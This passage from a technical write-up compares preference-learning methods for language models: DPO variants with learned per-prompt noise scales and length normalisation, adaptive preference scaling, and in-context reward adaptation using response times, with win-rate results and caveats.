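| Advantage-only, learned q | 58.3% | 56.9% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual, learned q | 58.8% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Length-normalised whole-residual, q = 1 | not reported | not reported | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Length-normalised whole-residual, learned q | 62.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 65.3% |
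| SimPO | 54.1% | 51.2% | 61.0% | 58.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 5 points either way for 400 prompts and 3.5 for 800. Without length normalisation, learning q helped the smaller model but made little difference to the larger one. With length normalisation, it raised the larger model's win rate by 6.0 and 8.8 points over the version with q fixed at 1. When the judge compared these two versions directly on the 800 prompts, the one with learned q won 57.7% of the time (interval 54.3% to 61.0%). This comparison is the clearest evidence that learning q is useful, because both versions use margins and length normalisation.

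Results were similar on AlpacaEval with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared each model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.6% with learned noise, 17.8% with q fixed at 1 and 16.4% for ordinary DPO. In a smaller test of 1-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2, the length-normalised method beat DPO in 64.7% of comparisons and SimPO beat DPO in 63.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

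All these models used a single training seed, and the confidence intervals reflect only variation in the choice of test prompts. The method needs five pilot models, so it uses considerably more computation than DPO even though the final training run is the same length.

The win rate can improve even when the method has not found the annotators' noise. An earlier variant predicted, from the prompt alone, how widely annotators' strength labels would be spread, and used the prediction to set q. The correlation between predicted and actual spread on held-out prompts was only 0.015, yet the resulting 1-billion-parameter model won 56.0% of comparisons with DPO on the 400 prompts and 54.4% on the 800. A useful further control would be to shuffle the fitted values of q between prompts before the final training run. If the improvement survived, it could not come from matching noise levels to prompts.

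### A separate scale for every comparison

Adaptive preference scaling, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no strength labels or anchors. According to Khorasani and colleagues, it learns a scale for each comparison during training. Its DPO version divides the gap by q and multiplies the loss by the same number:

loss = −q log σ(G/q).

Only dividing the gap by q would give noisy comparisons less influence, as in a statistical model of noisy choices. Also multiplying the loss by q restores their weight when the gap is near zero.

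This loss always falls as q gets smaller, whichever response the annotator chose. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.95 for q = 2, 0.31 for q = 1 and 0.06 for q = 0.5. A penalty or limit must therefore set the size of q, because the choices cannot. One label per comparison also gives no evidence of how often people would make the same choice again. The scale is best understood as a way to adapt the training rather than an estimate of noise. In one dialogue experiment that Khorasani and colleagues cite, a version with a quadratic penalty won 56.0% of comparisons with the original model, while ordinary DPO won 53.4%.

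### Rewards that depend on the person or task

A more flexible approach lets the whole reward function change with the task or the person, so it can capture differences in taste as well as scale. One way is to train a separate reward model for each known group, but a new kind of annotator then requires more training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) instead gives a transformer a few of a person's choices as examples, and the transformer predicts the person's next choice without retraining.

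Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a vector of feature weights that can differ from other people's in both direction (taste) and length (scale). To analyse the method, Sun and colleagues use a very simple one-layer transformer. For each example, it multiplies the difference in features by +1 or −1, depending on the choice. It then averages the results and converts the average into weights using a fixed matrix learned from other people's choices.

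They prove that this model can remain wrong even with unlimited examples. Suppose the two responses always differ by 1 on a single feature. A person with a weight of 1 chooses the response with more of it 73.1% of the time, so the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's averages 0.46. A person with a weight of 3 does so 95.3% of the time, for an average of 0.91. The second average is only about twice the first, although the weight is three times as large. If the model multiplies averages by 2.16, which is right for the first person, it gives the second a weight of 1.96 and predicts 87.6% instead of 95.3%. The model again compresses the scale, making a very consistent person look less consistent than they are.

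Sun and colleagues conclude that binary choices make this kind of adaptation impossible, even for expressive transformers with unlimited data, but their proof covers only the one-layer model. In the example, a nonlinear conversion from averages to weights would give the correct weights for both people. More generally, given unlimited choices, ordinary logistic regression recovers a person's weights if the features vary in every direction, as the paper assumes. A deeper network might learn to do the same.

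Their remedy is to include response times with the examples, and they report better predictions for new people on simulated and real decisions. The drift-diffusion model suggests why response times could help a simple model. If choices count as +1 and −1, dividing their average by the mean response time gives v/b, the value difference divided by the amount of evidence the person requires. This ratio is linear in the value difference, so a nonlinear conversion is unnecessary. But the ratio still depends on b, so for the same value difference, a person who requires twice as much evidence gets half the estimate.

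In-context adaptation needs several choices from each person, a record of who made them, and, in the proposed version, response times. It can predict the choices of someone with unusual tastes, which a model that learns only a noise level for each prompt would treat as noise. But accurate predictions do not show whether someone with small weights cares less than other people or chooses less consistently.
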